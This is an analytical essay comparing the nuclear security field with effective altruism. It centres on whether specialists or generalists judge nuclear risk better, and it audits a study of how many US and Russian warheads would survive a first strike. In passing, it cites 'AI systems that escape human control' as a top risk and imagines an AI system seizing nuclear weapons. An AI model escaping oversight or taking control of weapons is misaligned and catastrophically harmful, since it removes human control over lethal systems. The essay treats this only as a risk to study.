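# Lessons from nuclear security for effective altruism's work on catastrophic risk

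## The two communities and how their argument began

The nuclear security field consists of the officials, scholars, engineers and campaigners who, since 1945, have worked to prevent nuclear war, stop more states from acquiring the bomb, and keep bomb material away from thieves and terrorists. Effective altruism (EA) is a much younger movement, whose members use evidence and explicit comparison to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of them study catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that kills a large share of humanity, and can draw on the nuclear field's eighty years of experience with one such risk. In 2021 and 2022 people from the two communities began to address each other directly. They soon disagreed about who is competent to judge nuclear danger: specialists with long training or professional experience, or able outsiders.

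Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a yearly survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 4,012 were with operational forces, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The total was around 70,000 in 1986, according to *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, the EA movement's best-known careers organisation. But the recent decline comes from dismantling retired warheads, and the number of usable ones has grown since about 2017. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, as DW reported.

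### The nuclear security field

"Nuclear security" has a narrow official sense and a broad one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states protect nuclear material and facilities, uses the narrow sense. Its guidance for governments, the *Nuclear Security Series*, defines the term as preventing, detecting and responding to deliberate malicious acts involving radioactive material. Accidents and the hazards of normal operation belong to nuclear safety, and a missile war between the United States and Russia is not a nuclear security problem in this sense. *Nuclear security*, a topic page on the EA Forum, where the movement publishes much of its research, uses the broad sense, which includes every measure for managing the risks from nuclear weapons and materials. Effective altruists and nuclear specialists argue about the subject in this broad sense.

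Nuclear security covers several kinds of work. Deterrence researchers study which forces and threats will dissuade an enemy from attacking. Arms controllers negotiate limits on the weapons that states already have, and work out how to verify compliance through inspections, data exchanges and monitoring. Nonproliferation specialists try to stop more states from building nuclear weapons. Their main instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would disarm. Weapon safety engineers and officers guard against accidental or unauthorised detonation, and others protect the enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used to make a bomb.

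Deterrence is the older of the two fields. *The “Consensual Straitjacket”* (Hurlburt, Weingarten et al., 2019) traces the American field to a small group of political theorists and scientists who worked in secrecy after the Second World War. They came from leading universities and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. The field then spread into the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the National Security Council. Arms control and nonproliferation developed in the 1960s, as successive administrations accepted international limits, and led to new offices.

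The branches appear to differ in how open they are to newcomers. Hurlburt and colleagues interviewed 23 women who had worked on American nuclear policy at various times since the 1970s. The women described the deterrence side as closed and hierarchical, with a "priesthood" of long-serving insiders who decided which ideas and people got a hearing. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, recalled that "you had to master the technical details before you could have an opinion". Another interviewee said that entry required 20 or 25 years of experience. Arms control and nonproliferation offices seemed to them far more open. The group was small and wholly American, and the study was about the treatment of women, not amateurs. Still, it shows that insiders were complaining about gatekeeping (the use of jargon, credentials or secrecy to keep newcomers out of a debate) three years before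 the quarrel with effective altruists.

### Effective altruism and the comparison of causes

Effective altruists usually choose a problem before they choose a project. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* states the usual test, which is to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. The standard terms are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. If many people already work on a problem, they have probably taken the best opportunities, so one more person achieves less. Effective altruists therefore compare problems by what an extra person or dollar would achieve, and a terrible problem that thousands of people work on can rank below a smaller one that hardly anyone works on.

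The scale of a catastrophe depends on whom one counts. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists see a vast difference between a war that kills most people and a war that kills everyone, because killing everyone also prevents all later generations from existing. This is why the movement is interested in existential risk, the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

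Nuclear war shows how much this choice matters. 80,000 Hours estimates a 20 to 50 percent chance of some nuclear war in the next hundred years, and about a 10 percent chance of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Yet it puts the existential risk at only about 1 in 10,000. The most likely route to extinction is nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow if smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, and even then some people would probably survive, especially in the southern hemisphere. The evidence on neglectedness is mixed. Governments spend perhaps $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, of which 80,000 Hours considers only about $1 billion well targeted, while philanthropists spend around $30 million. It calls the problem "somewhat tractable" and warns that poorly chosen work could do harm.

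Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could see the first two probabilities and rank nuclear war near the top of any list of problems. A longtermist focuses on the 1 in 10,000 and ranks it lower, roughly where the movement does. For years 80,000 Hours rated nuclear security just below its highest priorities. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) then merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, because much of the worst risk from a great power war is nuclear. Its 2026 list puts AI systems that escape human control, AI-enabled seizures of power and pandemics at the top, with great power conflict further down. This lower ranking is not evidence that nuclear danger has shrunk, because the organisation decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AI and warns that its views on other problems rest mainly on past research.

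Opinion among ordinary members moved the same way. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, report on about 1,850 respondents, who rated AI risks and global health highest. Ratings of nuclear security rose between 2018 and 2020, then fell between 2020 and 2024. Respondents also leaned slightly against the movement deferring to mainstream experts on most topics. Those more sceptical of deferring tended to rate AI risk higher, but neither this scepticism nor longtermism was strongly associated with ratings of nuclear security.

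### Deterrence, targets and near misses

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Strategists developed nuclear deterrence around 1950, when they saw no technical defence against the bomb and settled for making its use more damaging to the attacker. For the threat to work, enough weapons must survive a surprise attack to make retaliation certain, and leaders on both sides must be rational and well informed. States also use the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter conventional invasion and biological attack, as 80,000 Hours' *Why you might not want to work on nuclear disarmament* points out.

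Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's forces and what supports them, while countervalue targeting aims at its cities and people. Both appear in a scenario by the American defence writers Norman Haller and Peter Pry, which came up in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (2022). Russia or China destroys most of the American missiles in their silos, a counterforce strike, but spares Washington. The attacker's leader telephones the president and threatens to destroy Los Angeles and New York if the United States retaliates. If the president gives in, deterrence has failed. A major weakness of the scenario is that American submarines would still be at sea with their missiles. The line between the two kinds of target is also disputed in practice. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 disclaims any plan to threaten civilians on purpose, but that would still allow a strike on an arms factory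 or a defence ministry in the middle of a city.

A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope past a threshold that matters to those fighting. For example, the side losing a conventional war might fire a single low-yield nuclear weapon as a warning. The other side can see the missile launch but can't tell the size of the warhead until it lands, so it may respond as if the attack were larger than it is.

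A near miss is an accident, false alarm or crisis that could have led to a nuclear detonation or war but did not. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a rocket launched to study the aurora for an American Trident missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate. Russia had received advance notice of the launch, but it had not reached the operators.

Specialists draw opposite conclusions from such episodes. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan set out the two positions in the early 1990s, using organisation theory. Optimists see a high-reliability organisation, in which training and redundancy catch errors before they do harm, as they have every time so far. Pessimists expect "normal accidents", because the parts of a system this complex will sooner or later interact in ways nobody foresaw. Each view has senior supporters in the American military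 and civilian establishment, so an outsider who wants to defer to the specialists still has to choose which ones.

### From a conference talk to a podcast remark

Effective altruists had studied nuclear war for some time before the argument began. The EA Forum lists, for example, a June 2019 series of posts by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez on how likely and how deadly a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would be. In October 2021, Joan Rohlfing spoke at the movement's conference, Effective Altruism Global, in London. She was then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001 to reduce nuclear and biological threats. She had worked in the field for 35 years, including at the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the House Armed Services Committee.

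Rohlfing made her case using her audience's own criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. She said nuclear catastrophe was important because deterrence requires a system of thousands of weapons and hundreds of thousands of people to work perfectly forever, and because nobody had seriously studied what happens when power, water, trade and government all fail together. She called it neglected because governments were spending on new weapons while philanthropists, including the MacArthur Foundation, left the field. She considered it tractable because only nine states had to change course, and modern sensors and data analysis could support verification that was impossible in 1950.

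She also estimated the probability of a catastrophic nuclear event, which specialists seldom do. She put it at about half a percent a year, and at 40 percent over the remaining 79 years of the century. The second figure comes from multiplying the first by 79. A risk that recurs each year should be compounded instead, which gives about 33 percent. The error makes little difference to her case, but her listeners tend to notice such errors.

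Her listeners asked where the half percent came from. In *AMA*, an online question session that December, Rohlfing (2021) answered that any such probability is "a judgment call, no matter who provides it". Engineers can estimate how often a machine will fail from its past performance, but no comparable data exist for a system that includes tens of thousands of human decision-makers and shifting world politics. She had based her estimate on her experience inside the system, its record of accidents and false alarms, the military's declining care in handling the weapons after the Cold War, and her reading of relations between the great powers. With Russian forces then massing near Ukraine, she thought the current risk might be as much as ten times higher. The two communities were still on warm terms, and Rohlfing called the EA community "the new vanguard" and offered it the advice of NTI's experts.

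On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded an interview with Rohlfing. They agreed that a false alarm during a crisis could start a war that nobody wanted. Someone had once loaded a training tape into the American warning system, and the national security adviser heard that several hundred missiles were on their way. Officers who see such a warning in a quiet month suspect a mistake, but they might believe it during an invasion in Europe.

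But Rohlfing now said she would at least double her estimate of half a percent, whereas in December she had spoken of raising it by a factor of up to ten. A few weeks earlier, NTI staff had each written down, without conferring, the chance of a major nuclear event by the end of the century. Many put it at 90 to 95 percent, which works out at 3 to 4 percent a year. Rohlfing's own answer was by far the lowest, so specialists in one office differed severalfold. She also criticized her hosts, saying that many effective altruists were "overly focused on nuclear winter" as the one path to extinction and paid too little attention to a war that left survivors but wrecked the systems they depend on.

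By 27 February members of the EA Forum were discussing what the risk of a nuclear attack meant for their personal decisions. On 10 March Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, published estimates of nuclear risk, including the danger to someone living in London. Five days later Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors sympathetic to the movement, announced a grant programme for nuclear security. On 26 March a long reply to Samotsvety by Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist, appeared on the forum.

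Jeffrey Lewis, a political scientist who works on arms control and hosts the *Arms Control Wonk* podcast, was blunter. In an episode on *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Fred Kaplan's history of the early nuclear strategists, he called effective altruists' work on nuclear risk "as misguided as the Strategic Air Command's original" approach to the weapons, referring to the force that once ran America's nuclear bombers. A forum post, *I’m interviewing sometimes EA critic Jeffrey Lewis (AKA Arms Control Wonk)*, transcribes the passage. Lewis was explaining why his field struggles to raise money. He added that deterrence takes so long to explain that donors give up, whereas anyone can see what a mosquito net is for. He named no particular error in the effective altruists' work, but he praised the reply by Scoblic, whom he considered fundamentally an effective altruist, so the two communities overlapped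 even in his example.

In July 2022 a contributor to the forum urged effective altruists to engage more with the established field, and Lewis's remark became part of the discussion. Lewis joined in with a much friendlier tone, writing that he had not meant to call the movement amateurish and was glad it existed. He was unimpressed by much of its nuclear work, but he mostly blamed his own colleagues for supplying poor data and excluding people.

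People have since drawn three different lessons from the nuclear record. Some think specialist knowledge is indispensable because untrained people make mistakes on this subject without noticing. Others think outside generalists, who work across many subjects without long training in each, can supply the explicit estimates, comparisons with other dangers, and new people that a closed and shrinking field lacks. A third group sees a warning in what followed when the strategists at RAND, who were also outsiders using quantitative methods, took up nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

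## The case for specialist knowledge

The case for specialist knowledge starts from the problem that newcomers to a subject don't know which of their own beliefs to check. Rob Wiblin made this point when he interviewed Jeffrey Lewis for 80,000 Hours in 2022. He said that amateurs lack so much context that they don't know what questions to ask. Almost the only remedy he had found was to write the best version he could and have someone with decades of experience correct it. Intelligence and care help less than one might hope, because a careful generalist checks the claims that look doubtful, and a false claim about an unfamiliar subject can look ordinary.

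Nuclear weapons are a particularly bad subject for learning by trial and error. A charity that misjudges how well mosquito nets work can discover the error by counting malaria cases. Estimates of what a large nuclear attack would do can't be tested against a real one, so a mistake can remain in a published study until someone who knows better happens to read it. This happened to the most detailed work that effective altruists had done on nuclear war.

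### An audit of one study

Luisa Rodriguez wrote a series on nuclear war for the EA research group Rethink Priorities in June 2019. One part, *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (Rodriguez 2019), estimates how many warheads the United States and Russia would each have left if the other tried to destroy its arsenal. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such an attack a secure second strike. Rodriguez estimated a range for each country's surviving submarine missiles, aircraft weapons and land-based missiles, then added the ranges together. She estimated that between 990 and 1,500 of about 1,800 deployed American warheads would survive, and between 450 and 1,240 of about 1,600 Russian ones. She concluded that either country could mount a massive second strike.

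Three years later, a naval writer who uses the name bean reviewed the study in *EA on nuclear war and expertise* (Bean, 2022). Bean called it a credible effort but said its author's lack of knowledge of the field had led to errors "ranging from the trivial to the serious". Bean had followed defence matters for more than 20 years, worked for a large defence contractor for five, and ran a blog on naval history. Most of the criticisms hold up against the original text, but some are much stronger than others.

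The smallest mistake is about how submarines hide. Rodriguez wrote that the plastic covering on American submarines "disperses radar signals instead of reflecting them". The covering is made of tiles that protect against sonar, which uses sound. No number in the study depends on this sentence, and bean called it a nitpick, though one that shows a professional reader that the author lacks expertise.

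The submarines in port are a more serious matter. Rodriguez expected "basically all" of the American missile submarines to survive, because nobody can reliably find one at sea. Bean agreed about submarines at sea. But each working submarine spends about a third of its time in port between patrols, even though it has two crews to keep it moving, and the two home bases would be the first targets of a surprise attack. Rodriguez never mentions American submarines in port, though she does raise the problem for Russia, whose submarines she thought vulnerable if few were on patrol. Her low estimate is more cautious than "basically all" suggests. It totals 990 warheads, with about 235 on aircraft and land missiles, which leaves about 755 on submarines, a fifth fewer than the 945 she started with.

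The study's worst passage is the one on bombers. Rodriguez wrote that many bombers sit at air bases and on aircraft carriers, and that early warning would probably give their pilots time to take off. She therefore expected 60 to 100 percent of the warheads for aircraft to survive. According to bean, the navy gave up its last carrier-based strategic bombers in the mid-1960s. Lighter aircraft on carriers kept a nuclear role until the early 1990s. *Navy Personnel Ordered Not To Discuss Public Nuclear Policy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a navy instruction that dates the removal of nuclear weapons from the navy's ships to 1992.

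The assumption about take-off weakens the estimate more. During the Cold War the air force kept some bombers armed and ready to leave within minutes, but ended this practice when the Soviet Union fell. Bean estimated that loading the weapons and briefing a crew would now take an hour or more, while a warhead could reach the base in 15 minutes. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) confirms that American bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. But Bean went too far in calling every part of Rodriguez's sentence about bases and carriers wrong. The nuclear bombers sit at just three air bases, which makes them easy to target.

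Bean also noticed that Rodriguez had left out the B-52. SIPRI counts 46 nuclear-capable B-52s, which carry cruise missiles, and 19 stealthy B-2s, which carry gravity bombs. About 200 of the 300 warheads at American bomber bases are for cruise missiles. Rodriguez wrote as if all American bombers were stealthy, and presented long-range cruise missiles as Russia's substitute for stealth.

The complaint about Russian submarines is weaker. Rodriguez cited a 2001 report on the Russian navy's poor readiness, and bean pointed out that funding for Russia's strategic forces was then at its lowest. But she cited it for the fleet's history and added that the navy had "drastically improved" since. She also used a 2013 article, which counted only five patrols by nine submarines in the previous year. She estimated that anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of the submarine warheads would survive, which amounts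 to admitting that she didn't know. The low end may still have come from the 2001 report, which quotes a readiness figure of 10 percent, but Rodriguez doesn't say so.

*Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia has nearly finished replacing most of its nuclear systems, but that upgrades to its land missiles and bombers are running late. SIPRI counts 13 Russian missile submarines, with about two in refit at any time. The number that matters for a first strike is how many of the others are at sea on a given day, which these newer figures don't include.

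Bean's list of errors was also incomplete. Rodriguez counted half of the 150 American weapons then in Europe as air-based and half as land-based, and gave the land-based half the same survival odds as missiles in silos. SIPRI lists only gravity bombs there, and those replaced earlier bombs of the same family. She also wrongly stated in a footnote that American aircraft carry ballistic missiles. Bean found fewer basic errors in the rest of the Rethink Priorities series, apart from its treatment of nuclear winter, where the dispute is about the science itself.

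### How many warheads would survive

The table shows how much these mistakes matter when applied to current forces. SIPRI estimates that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in January 2026. The third column applies Rodriguez's stated survival rates to them and counts the weapons in Europe as aircraft bombs, which they are. The last column assumes that a third of the submarines are in port, that no aircraft are in the air, and that the attack destroys all the submarines in port and all the aircraft on the ground. Both columns use Rodriguez's estimate that 1 to 25 percent of the silo missiles survive, and both leave out missile defence.

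| Location of warheads | Deployed, January 2026 | Survivors at Rodriguez's rates | Survivors with a third of submarines in port and no bombers airborne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 970 | 970 | 647 |
| Bomber bases in the United States | 300 | 180–300 | 0 |
| Air bases in Europe | 100 | 60–100 | 0 |
| Missile silos | 400 | 4–100 | 4–100 |
| Total | 1,770 | 1,214–1,470 | 651–747 |

About 650 to 750 warheads survive on the corrected assumptions, roughly half as many as before. Rodriguez's most optimistic assumption about missile defence is that it would save 15 percent of the warheads the attack would otherwise destroy. This would raise the upper figure to about 900, still below the bottom of her published range.

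Counting by submarine gives a slightly better result. Kristensen and colleagues and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* both report that eight to ten of the 14 American missile submarines are usually at sea. At about 90 warheads each, they keep 720 to 900 warheads out of reach. Only four or five of those submarines, with 360 to 450 warheads, can fire at short notice, and the others would need hours or days.

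The correction greatly reduces the number of surviving American warheads without changing Rodriguez's main conclusion. She thought that even 450 surviving Russian warheads would allow a "formidable second strike", and 650 American ones are well above that number. But her claim that only the silo missiles would suffer meaningful losses is false for a surprise attack. Her later estimates of deaths and famine also depend on how many warheads each side has left to fire. The day after she published, a reader called Kit found an arithmetic error of about 163 warheads and thought it might matter for that later work; correcting for bombers and submarines removes more than three times as many.

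How many submarines and bombers survive depends largely on how the war begins. If tension had been rising for days, the navy would probably have sent most of its submarines to sea, and the air force could have scattered its bombers to smaller airfields, which it has practised since 2019. Rodriguez's survival rate for bombers might then be about right. But the bombers would survive because of days of political warning, while her estimate relied on the few minutes of warning that radar gives.

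The bomber mistake may matter more for Russia. Rodriguez gave Russian bombers the same survival rate as American ones, and about 280 of the 450 warheads in her lowest Russian total are on aircraft. If an attack caught those aircraft on the ground too, the total would fall to about 170. Russia's bombers are vulnerable when parked. Ukrainian drones damaged several in 2025, and the fleet shrank from about 67 to 60. But the same total also assumes that only a tenth of Russia's submarine warheads survive, which may be far too few. The first assumption may make the total too high and the second may make it too low, and a reader without specialist knowledge could not tell which was worse.

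A colleague of Rodriguez who had helped to review the research replied to bean on the forum. They wrote that many experts had given feedback at the time, that nobody had refused to take the work seriously, and that the errors did little to undermine its main conclusions. The recalculation supports that last claim for the American arsenal. Submarines carry more than half of the deployed American warheads and most of them are at sea, so the conclusion would hold even if all the bombers were lost. But it took bean's audit to show this, because someone who believes that the bombers would escape has no reason to check whether the conclusion depends on them.

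The appeal to expert feedback is less convincing. Rodriguez thanks seven people by name, two of them founders of Rethink Priorities, and doesn't state anyone's field. The passage on bombers still contains the mistakes despite the feedback. "Expert" covers many kinds of people here, and someone could know the history of arms control thoroughly without knowing how long it takes to arm a B-52.

The colleague also admitted that Rethink Priorities often lacked the time to check every detail, and offered to correct mistakes. They said the organization now encouraged staff to build expertise and pressured them less to publish quickly. In October 2026 the EA Forum's copy of the study still contained the sentences about radar and aircraft carriers. Bean softened the claim that specialists would dismiss such work, writing instead that they might, and that errors like these would give "excellent ammo"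 to anyone looking for a reason to do so.

### Lewis's deeper criticisms

Most of the criticism Lewis gave 80,000 Hours would still apply if Rodriguez had got every fact right. Lewis explained that his original remark was an impression from a few pieces he had read. He had noticed that effective altruists put a lot of weight on the difference between counterforce and countervalue targeting, as if it could explain how a nuclear war would unfold. He called the terms "fossils from an era that doesn't really exist anymore", left over from an old argument about sparing cities.

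Lewis thinks that effective altruists often take counterforce to mean attacks on nuclear forces only, because the word contains "force". The American list of permitted targets also includes command posts, political and military leaders, conventional forces and what lawyers now call "war-sustaining industries", which can mean factories. During the Cold War, planners assigned several dozen warheads to a single hard-to-destroy radar in the suburbs of Moscow, so an attack classed as counterforce would also have killed people living nearby.

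The narrow meaning does little harm in the survivability study, because Rodriguez was asking how many weapons would survive an attack on them. It could do more harm in the next study of the series, Rethink Priorities' *How many people would be killed as a direct result of a US-Russia nuclear exchange?* There the expected number of deaths depends partly on the probability of countervalue targeting, because an attack on cities kills far more people than an attack on forces. Rodriguez arrived at about 88 million deaths using more pessimistic assumptions than her own about this probability and about escalation. But if an attack on "forces" also hits factories, ministries and suburbs, the difference in deaths between the two kinds of attack shrinks, and a better estimate of the probability won't help.

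Lewis's second example was a piece about reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel so that it can go into a bomb. Its author, whom Lewis did not name, argued that such plants must be difficult to build because few countries have them, and cited Wikipedia or something like it. Lewis said the count was too low and that even a correct count would not have supported the conclusion. A determined government could manage the engineering, but the United States has long discouraged other countries from building these plants, and the countries that have them have mostly been reluctant to export the technology.

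This mistake could lead to bad policy. Someone who believes the obstacle is technical will see little point in the diplomacy that keeps the number of plants low, and may worry too little about a government that has decided to ignore that diplomacy.

Lewis blamed such mistakes partly on secondary and tertiary sources. To find out which countries had reprocessing plants, he would make his own list by looking up the facilities under IAEA safeguards and adding the programmes outside them. He conceded that a newcomer would hardly know to do this, and again partly blamed his own field's data. Rodriguez's study fits his diagnosis fairly well. She took her warhead totals, which bean did not dispute, from the specialist surveys by Hans Kristensen and his co-authors. For submarine detection, she drew partly on a popular article from the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and bean suspected that a confused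 article of this sort had caused the mistake about radar.

Lewis's broadest complaint was that people treat a state as a single rational actor with consistent goals. He called this a general mistake, not one specific to effective altruists. Wiblin recognised it in himself, saying he tended to think about nuclear strategy with the game theory he might have learned in second-year economics. Lewis sees a government as a system that combines the preferences of voters, officials, politicians and officers, many of whom care more about other things, such as the next election.

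People can each make a reasonable choice and together produce a result none of them wants. Lewis's example came from the economist Thomas Schelling, one of his doctoral advisers, who once arrived to give a lecture and found the first two rows empty and the rest of the hall crowded. Schelling speculated that everyone had wanted to sit near the front but nobody had wanted to sit in the very first row, so they had all ended up further back than they liked.

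In a nuclear crisis, a president learns of an attack from a verbal report. Junior staff interpret data from sensors, which give false alarms and miss things, and their conclusions pass up the chain of command. Between 4 and 100 of the silo missiles in the table survive if the president waits for the attack to arrive, but all 400 could be in the air if the president launches on warning. The difference is at least as large as the whole stock of warheads at American bomber bases, and it depends on what a few people say in a few minutes. Rodriguez could reasonably hold the president's decision fixed in a study of which weapons would survive, but doing so would be much harder to justify in a study of how likely a war is.

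### Which mistakes a reviewer could catch

The sonar tiles, the aircraft carriers and the "land-based" bombs in Europe are factual errors. A reviewer with the right experience would spot them on a first reading, and a patient amateur with a good reference table could have caught the one about the bombs. Wiblin's red pen works well for this kind of mistake if the person holding it knows that specific topic.

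Errors of inference are harder to find because the stated facts may all be true. For example, a writer might reason that submarines will survive because they are nearly impossible to find at sea, that bomber pilots will escape because warning systems can detect missiles, or that reprocessing plants must be hard to build because few countries have them. A reviewer who checks the citations may find nothing wrong, since the missing information is not on the page. To catch these errors, the reviewer must already know that submarines return to port, that the bombers are not kept armed, and that the United States has spent decades persuading other governments not to pursue reprocessing.

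Review is least useful against errors of framing, such as dividing all attacks into counterforce and countervalue or treating a government as one mind. By the time a specialist sees the draft, the author has built the model around the frame, and the specialist would have to advise starting again. If Lewis is right that the mistake is general, the specialist may also share the frame. Specialists would have to be involved earlier, when the author is choosing the question. Bean advised finding people who know the subject and working with them, and the advantage of this over sending out a finished draft is clearest for framing errors.

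Generalists do catch some mistakes. Kit, who claimed only an "amateur impression" of the strategic questions, noticed that Rodriguez had added back 15 percent of the whole arsenal to account for missile defence, when she meant to add back 15 percent of the losses. Rodriguez agreed the same day and later lowered the top of her range from 1,660 to 1,500. Kit also asked what would happen if the United States launched before the attack arrived, a possibility Rodriguez had overlooked. A numerate reader found the faulty arithmetic in one day, but the mistake about bombers on aircraft carriers went uncorrected until bean pointed it out three years later.

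### Building on an old field

If newcomers cannot see what they are missing, they would do well to start from the field's existing work. In July 2022, a forum contributor urged effective altruists to engage with nuclear specialists, arguing that many able people had thought about nuclear strategy for decades, so easy improvements were probably gone and new ones would most likely come from adding to existing work. The contributor suspected that effective altruists had picked up the wrong habit from AI risk, a field so young that amateurs had recently made real contributions. Another forum member concluded more modestly that a newcomer could do the most good by spreading what earlier strategists had learned, so that governments did not abandon arms control treaties.

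The argument assumes that the field would have noticed and adopted good ideas, which long effort alone doesn't prove. It is also unclear which ideas a newcomer should build on. The contributor listed three ideas as achievements of the specialists: that arms control can work, that escalation is arguably a ladder with many rungs, and that counterforce is arguably better than countervalue. The last relies on a distinction that Lewis, a leading member of the field, considers outdated, so even someone who set out to defer to the specialists had picked up an idea that one of them rejects.

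A common objection to critics of effective altruism is that they rarely name a specific error. Forum members said this about Lewis's original podcast remark, and one suspected that "amateurish" was sometimes just a scolding for people whose estimates came out too low, or who used numbers at all. Lewis could reply that the errors take too long to explain, which may well be true of a mistake of framing. But his listeners couldn't learn anything from the remark or tell it from professional pride. His interview with Wiblin was a big improvement, though readers still can't look up the piece about reprocessing plants and judge it for themselves.

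Bean's audit answers the objection for one study. Bean quoted the study's sentences and explained what was wrong with them, so readers could check each charge, including those that turned out to be overstated. Bean held no position in nuclear policy, but had learned enough from twenty years of interest in ships and aircraft to find mistakes that the study's reviewers had left in. This specialist knowledge is real, but a newcomer looking for it should not search only among people with official titles.

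## The case for outside generalists

A donor can't spend the same dollar on preventing both nuclear war and pandemics, so somebody has to judge where it would do more good. A specialist can correct a study of nuclear war without knowing the answer. Rob Wiblin made this case for generalists when he interviewed Jeffrey Lewis for 80,000 Hours. He said effective altruists were still largely choosing between problems, so they needed people who knew something about nuclear weapons and could weigh them against pandemics, climate change and global health. He admitted that such people were likely to make errors on each subject. But he thought he had also seen specialists make "terrible mistakes" when they attempted the comparison, because being a generalist is in a way a specialism of its own. He gave no example of these mistakes, so this part of his argument is hard to check.

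The comparison needs explicit probabilities. Suppose a project would remove one percent of the yearly risk of nuclear war. If that risk is 1 in 100, the project prevents ten times as much war as it would if the risk were 1 in 1,000, which could decide whether it ranks above a project on pandemics. Lewis showed how hard it is to be explicit when he put the risk of war with Russia or China at "1 in 100, 1 in 1,000" without giving a time period. That risk is small from day to day but becomes alarming as it compounds. If he meant per year, the chance of war over a century is anywhere from 10 to 63 percent. If he meant 1 in 1,000 per day, the chance of war within a year is about 30 percent.

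A donor also needs to know how the money would lower the risk, so generalists ask for the steps from grant to result. For example, a grant might pay for a study of false alarms that persuades officials to change a procedure, making a mistaken launch less likely. Once someone has written the steps down, a critic can challenge the weakest one, and a donor can compare the whole chain with one for stockpiling vaccines.

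Some specialists do think across several risks. John Steinbruner, who supervised Lewis's doctorate, regarded climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as essentially one problem, because states acting separately couldn't solve any of them. That is a serious idea about diplomacy, but it doesn't help a donor decide which of the three to fund next. Lewis accepted that comparing priorities was reasonable for people with funding to allocate.

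### Eight reasons to work on nuclear risk

This way of thinking produced, for example, a list on the EA Forum that a former nuclear risk researcher at Rethink Priorities drafted in late 2021. The list gives eight goals that an effective altruist might have in working on nuclear risk, and what several of them would imply.

| Goal | Work it would favour |
|---|---|
| Prevent wars that lead fairly directly to extinction or permanent ruin | Avoiding the largest wars, with many powerful warheads on densely populated targets |
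| Prevent long-term damage that is harder to foresee | A wider range of cases, including ten detonations on cities or 400 on missile silos |
| Reduce harm in the near term | Less attention to very unlikely extremes |
| Build individuals' skills and contacts for later work on other risks | Nuclear jobs, if they are better training than cybersecurity, for example |
| Build the movement's knowledge, contacts and credibility | Work that policymakers notice and respect |
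| Produce research that is useful for other risks | Histories of treaties and arms races, written with AI or biology in mind |
| Attract and keep members | Visible work on nuclear risk |
| Correct the movement's own mistakes | Explaining particular errors and what led to them |

The list is useful because people who agree that nuclear risk deserves money may want that money to achieve quite different things. One entry under the first goal covers an AI system seizing nuclear weapons. Persuading political leaders not to launch would do almost nothing to prevent that, but limiting arsenals so that they could not strike many cities might help. Someone who thinks only of "reducing nuclear risk" could easily miss this difference.

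The rest might startle a nuclear specialist. Five of the eight goals concern benefits to the movement or its other causes, and the researcher tentatively ranked reducing near-term harm below building careers and attracting members. This order comes mainly from longtermism, and no fact about nuclear weapons could settle whether it is right. The researcher was also uneasy about some of it, suspecting that people who already found nuclear war interesting might be exaggerating the indirect benefits of working on it, and that using the subject to recruit could look like bait and switch. The first draft, which took about three hours, describes several paths from action to result but gives no probability for any of them, so it supplies only half of what the comparison requires.

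### What Lewis concedes

Lewis told Wiblin that his field lacked the analytic habits he saw among effective altruists. Its members seldom estimate how likely a nuclear war is, quantify the ways one could start, or explain how their work is supposed to change anything. He thought most of them were just uncomfortable doing so. He compared them to baseball fans in the 1970s, who wanted to win in a style they were attached to and hated the first attempts to analyse the game statistically.

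The comparison with baseball somewhat overstates what statisticians can offer in nuclear security. A baseball season produces thousands of results that can prove a theory wrong, but there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. Numerical estimates are easier to compare than veterans' hunches, but only tests of forecasting accuracy could show whether they are any closer to the truth.

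Lewis had a better example from his own experience. Thomas Schelling used to compare deterrence to driving, saying he was confident that no pedestrian would step out in front of his car. Lewis looked up how often drivers hit pedestrians and found that about one driver in 1,000 does so each year, which seemed to him high for a yearly risk of nuclear war. He had checked a famous strategist's intuition against a base rate (how often an event has happened in comparable cases), as a forecaster would, and the check required no special knowledge of nuclear weapons.

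Lewis had already blamed his colleagues for giving outsiders poor data, and China's new missile silos show how much this can matter. His team was the first to publicly identify a field of them, and other groups then found more. American officials assumed that every silo would hold a missile. Lewis's team thought China might be hiding perhaps 50 missiles among several hundred silos, so that an attacker would have to hit them all. When pressed, the Department of Defense conceded that it didn't know. A forecaster who treats the official assumption as fact could get China's arsenal badly wrong even if their reasoning is sound.

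Wiblin suggested that effective altruists could also offer open-mindedness, because they had no side to defend yet, though he said this might change over the decades. Lewis agreed. The American military mockingly calls someone who turns up proposing changes "the good idea fairy". Lewis found the same attitude among opponents of current nuclear policy, many of whom treat changing their minds as deserting their team.

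### How gatekeeping works

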